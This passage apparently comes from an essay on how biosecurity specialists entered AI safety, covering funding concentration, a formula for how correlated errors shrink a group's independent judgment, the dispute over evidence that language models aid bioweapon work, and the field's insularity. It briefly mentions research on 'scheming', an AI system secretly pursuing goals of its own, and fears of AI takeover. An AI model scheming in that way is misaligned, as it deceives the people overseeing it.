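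Nobody seems to have surveyed the sex, ethnicity or nationality of the people who moved from biosecurity to AI, and guessing from their names would be worthless. There were too few of them to change the field's demographics much, even if they were very different from the people already in it. The 2019 estimates were 430 people working on AI risk and 96 on biosecurity. If, for illustration, a quarter of the AI people and half of the biosecurity people were women, and all 96 had moved, the share of women in AI risk work would have risen from 25% to just under 30%.

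Transformer describes AI safety as highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Nearly all of the twenty careers compared earlier led to employers in Britain or the United States, so these recruits did little to spread the field around the world. The signatories of the 2025 statement on AI and biology were more international, with eight of the 40 at institutions in Asia or Africa, but signing it does not show that someone works in the field.

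The recruits did least to broaden the field's funding, because so many of them came with money from Open Philanthropy, which was already the dominant funder. At Oxford, the range of funders probably narrowed as work on biosecurity and AI risk grew. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute spent about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants, and Open Philanthropy listed the European Research Council among the institute's other funders. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded the institute up to about £4.5 million a year, although the institute could not spend it all.

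Other donors have since appeared, including the OpenAI Foundation, which has funded SecureBio. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' report and was also one of the Oxford institute's funders in 2017. A second donor makes researchers less dependent on one foundation's approval, but it does less to widen the range of questions they can get funding to study if both donors have similar concerns.

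The evidence on institutional background is mixed. Horvitz and Diggans had built careers with no known longtermist tie, and Casagrande's firm had a grant but came from the older biosecurity profession. Sandbrink and Nelson came from an institute that had employed AI risk researchers for years, so their moves brought in no new institution. Among the 40 signatories, at least a quarter had some longtermist tie and most could not be classified. These figures are not enough to establish whether the field's institutional base has broadened.

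Critics and defenders of the field both tend to overestimate how much a CV reveals about a person's worldview. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main danger was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected and found the experts split on many important questions. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreements show that belonging to the field does not determine what a person believes.

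Biosecurity researchers also disagree among themselves. Pannu and Nelson's group differed over regulating biological AI models, and Casagrande's experts worried about harms that would never threaten humanity's future. But most disagreement inside the network has been about which safeguards to adopt and when. Lentzos, who was outside the network, most clearly made the more basic objection that catastrophic risks get too much of the attention.

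### How much agreement is worth

These distinctions matter because people who make the same mistakes cannot correct one another. Statisticians have a simple way to express the loss.

Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a particular model would let an amateur make a pathogen. Their errors are of the same typical size, with variance s², and any two judges' errors correlate at r. If r is 0, one judge's error is no guide to another's. If r is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m judges whose errors are independent has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

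m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors (r) | Ten judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Hiring more people of the same kind soon adds very little. With a correlation of r = 0.5 between judges, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent judges, because the limit is 1/r. Adding an eleventh judge of the same kind to a group of ten raises the group's value from 1.82 to 1.83 independent judges.

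An outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's can raise the group's effective number of independent opinions to 2.82, but only if the outsider's opinion gets more than a third of the total weight. If the outsider gets one equal vote among eleven, the number is only about 2.2. A community that recruits one dissenting biologist and then weights everyone's opinion equally therefore loses much of what the biologist could contribute.

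Nobody has measured r, the correlation between people's errors, for the people in these cases, and it can't be inferred from shared membership alone. Colleagues at one institute may make opposite mistakes, and strangers may make the same mistake because they rely on the same flawed experiment. Agreement doesn't prove that r is high either, because people also agree when they are right.

How correlated people's errors are also depends on the question. A virologist and a programmer probably make largely unrelated errors about whether a laboratory protocol would work, even if they share an office. But they may have learned from the same people how much to worry about a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Adding a biologist from a longtermist institute to a group could therefore improve its judgment of the protocol nearly as much as adding a fully independent judge, but barely improve its judgment of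 the disaster.

### The dispute over open models

In the 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn tried to show that a body of evidence was much smaller than it looked. 1a3orn started with a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about openly releasing powerful models and followed its citations on biological risk. The paper was probably the one on open-source AI that Moulange worked on during his fellowship there.

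The essay sets two tests for such evidence. A model must give people information they cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as obtaining materials, a model can remove at most 0.1% of the difficulty.

1a3orn found almost nothing that passed. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and that the added danger was probably small but growing, but outsiders could not see the data behind that judgement. Sandbrink had called the risks largely speculative, so his paper could not support much on its own. The main experiment was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. The policy paper cited that exercise along with Sandbrink and a statement from Helena Biosecurity, both of which cited it too, so a reader who counted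 references would have counted one weak experiment several times. A follow-up paper by Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues also lacked a comparison with ordinary web searches.

1a3orn then noted that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked, and half a million to the think tank behind Helena Biosecurity. It had also funded Sandbrink, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and, by an oversight, paid for experiments that could not answer the question. Or it might have wanted something scientific enough to cite in a policy paper's footnotes. 1a3orn added that the truth could be somewhere in between.

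James Smith correctly replied that the foundation had also paid for work with the opposite conclusion. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that only well-resourced groups that set out to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe, and that AI does not remove the main obstacle. Montague acknowledges grants from Open Philanthropy. Smith also said that the essay had not cited this work, but he seems to have been mistaken. 1a3orn mentions, without naming it, a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute that seems to make the same argument, and wonders why effective altruists had ignored it. 1a3orn does not mention who paid for that paper.

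Montague worked at both the Oxford institute and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and was arguing against colleagues. Sandberg and Nelson had proposed in 2020 that many minor actors, such as disgruntled students, might together account for most of the danger. Montague rejected this, but thanked them and Sandbrink in the acknowledgements for criticising drafts, and Esvelt for "cordial disagreements". People in the same institutions, with money from the same funder, could evidently reach opposite conclusions about who is dangerous.

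This is good evidence against the idea that the foundation paid for only one answer. It does not fix the weaknesses of the experiments, because Montague offered a theoretical argument and no new data. It also changed little. Montague thought that screening DNA orders would do little for security, but people at institutions the foundation funds have kept campaigning for screening.

Other commenters thought 1a3orn had misread the policy paper, which did not recommend banning the open models that existed then and said so fairly plainly in a footnote. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, and made the essay's ending more tentative. Someone who had worked for 18 months at another organisation funded by the foundation could recall only one project that the foundation had requested.

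The SecureBio researchers also conceded some points. One co-author of the follow-up paper admitted that a comparison with Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author still thought the main point held, because future models would act as cheap expert tutors rather than just repeat what was on the internet. A co-author who posts as a g called some of the criticism reasonable and said the team had revised the paper to say that extra training on virology had not noticeably improved the model's answers. 1a3orn had complained that this revision had no supporting evidence.

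Effective altruists were less receptive to the charge against the funder. In the discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one commenter objected to ignoring the charge, although they were not sure they agreed with it. Another did not understand why the person who raised it was getting downvotes.

1a3orn was largely right about the experiments, which anyone can confirm by checking whether the papers have comparison groups. The suggestion of propaganda is much weaker, because researchers in a hurry would have produced the same papers. The forecast about future models has held up better than the experiments offered to support it. OpenAI's later assessments of its models were much less reassuring than RAND's 2024 study. More recently, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Moulange expects AI agents to soon run specialised biological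 tools for users and explain the results in plain language. Such agents would weaken Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots that help amateurs and design tools that help experts.

Reviews of the evidence now come from a wider range of employers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, has contributors from Stanford, MIT, the AI company Cohere and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. A company that sells language models has its own reasons to prefer a low estimate of the danger. If Cohere tends to estimate too low and a longtermist funder too high, a reader still gains from hearing both.

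### Insularity and the case for insiders

In December 2025 the journalist Celia Ford wrote in Transformer that the wider field was a small, homogeneous community that trained, funded and published its own researchers. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into AI risk work since January 2024. Researchers and funders in the Bay Area often worked in the same few buildings, and many were close friends or partners. Ford thought that in this setting people could mistake groupthink for truth and a few ideas could dominate the field's priorities.

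One of Ford's examples comes from the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. A team of researchers compared this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. The team wanted better evidence because it took the danger from AI seriously. A biosecurity tester who already expects catastrophe could likewise read too much into a chatbot's half-correct answer and see it as a near miss.

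Ford also reports the insiders' side. Effective altruists dominate AI safety partly because they took it up early, when most academics dismissed it. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said his colleagues had until recently thought the subject "very fringe". Government agencies have had little interest in funding such research, so donors who feared AI were often the only ones available. People who know each other also work faster. Alex Altair, who had recently been hiring for a research team, said that a stranger's application takes far more checking than a message from someone familiar. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that waiting three months for a conference paper is like waiting three years in other fields.

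Some of these arguments apply to biosecurity better than others. Effective altruists paid for most of the philanthropic work on worst-case biological risks, but they were not early to biosecurity as a whole. Trust probably matters more in biosecurity than in the rest of AI safety. People who check a model's advice about pathogens handle information that should not circulate, so organisations reasonably prefer people whose discretion they have already seen. That preference makes the testing safer, but it also keeps out critics they don't yet know.

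Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as disclosed in Ford's article, so it helped pay for criticism of the field it supports.

### What a newcomer must be able to do

The formula for independent judges treats a group's knowledge as an average of separate opinions, so it leaves out how people change one another's opinions by arguing. *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, by the philosopher Helen Longino, treats this arguing as central. Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which researchers often do not notice they are making. Colleagues can catch an assumption peculiar to one person, but an assumption shared by the whole community escapes criticism, and researchers may even become more confident in it because it seems to have survived so much scrutiny.

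RAND found that 2023 models did not significantly improve plans for an attack. Whether that is reassuring depends on assumptions about how fast models improve and how much a small chance of an enormous disaster should count. A biologist can challenge assumptions about laboratory work. But Open Philanthropy selected its biosecurity scholars partly by asking about their interest in the long-run future, so they are less likely than other biologists to question how much that future should count.

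Longino's remedy is criticism from other communities as well as from within. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) says that, on her account, only such criticism can check preferences that evidence cannot settle. According to Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science*, mixed communities have an advantage because their members start from different assumptions and so notice more of them. Longino does not ask a community to abandon an assumption just because an outsider has shown that it is open to doubt. Longtermists could still give great weight to future generations, but they would have to hold that view less confidently.

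Longino thinks a community needs four things for criticism to be effective: recognised places for it, a real response to it, public standards that both sides can appeal to, and "tempered equality of intellectual authority". A newcomer from biosecurity therefore needs these conditions, as well as a job, to criticise the field effectively.

Newcomers need places to raise objections. AI safety has busy online forums, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the paper that 1a3orn criticized, now puts its reports through double-blind peer review, according to Righetti. This keeps reviewers from deferring to an author's name. In biosecurity, secrecy about dangerous information removes some of these opportunities to object, as Nadia complained.

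For the field to count as more diverse, objections also have to change something. SecureBio's researchers revised a paper in response to objections, and 1a3orn revised the essay. Montague's dissenting paper had less effect. According to 1a3orn, neither the two main online forums nor the institute's own website had mentioned it. The foundation had paid for the paper, but readers who might have responded to it did not.

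Public standards are hardest to meet when part of the evidence is secret. A SecureBio employee who welcomed *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for new laws based on secret evidence should be beyond reproach in everything it does publish. It should say in advance what would prove it wrong and pay trusted people who disagree to work with it. Newcomers with security clearance or laboratory experience could do that work without making the details public.

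A field can have equality of authority without giving everyone's opinion the same weight on every subject. It would be enough for a biologist who doubts the field's priorities to get the same hearing as one who finds a mistake in a virology question. AI researchers have an obvious reason to defer to the biologist on virology but not on priorities, and a newcomer whose salary comes from a grant may decide not to raise such doubts.

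For the field to be more diverse, newcomers must be able to dissent without losing their funding. Montague did so at least once, and Nadia criticised the foundation that was paying for her research. But researchers in Washington would criticise effective altruist funders only anonymously, and Nancy Connell described pressure to write what a donor wanted to read. People who stayed silent have left no record, so the known dissenters may make dissent look safer than it is.

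Researchers can disagree more easily when they have another way to earn a living. Esvelt has a university laboratory, Pannu could return to hospital medicine, and Horvitz draws a salary from Microsoft. A young researcher whose scholarship, first job and references all came from the same network has much more to lose by disagreeing. By this measure, recruited specialists and funded partners are usually freer to disagree than existing members. That doesn't necessarily make them sceptics, and Esvelt has been among the most alarmed of all.

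The best evidence would come from comparing the later grants of people who publicly opposed a funder's priorities with those of colleagues who had agreed with the funder. Nobody seems to have done this. Published grant records would supply part of the data, but the funder would also have to disclose the applications it rejected.
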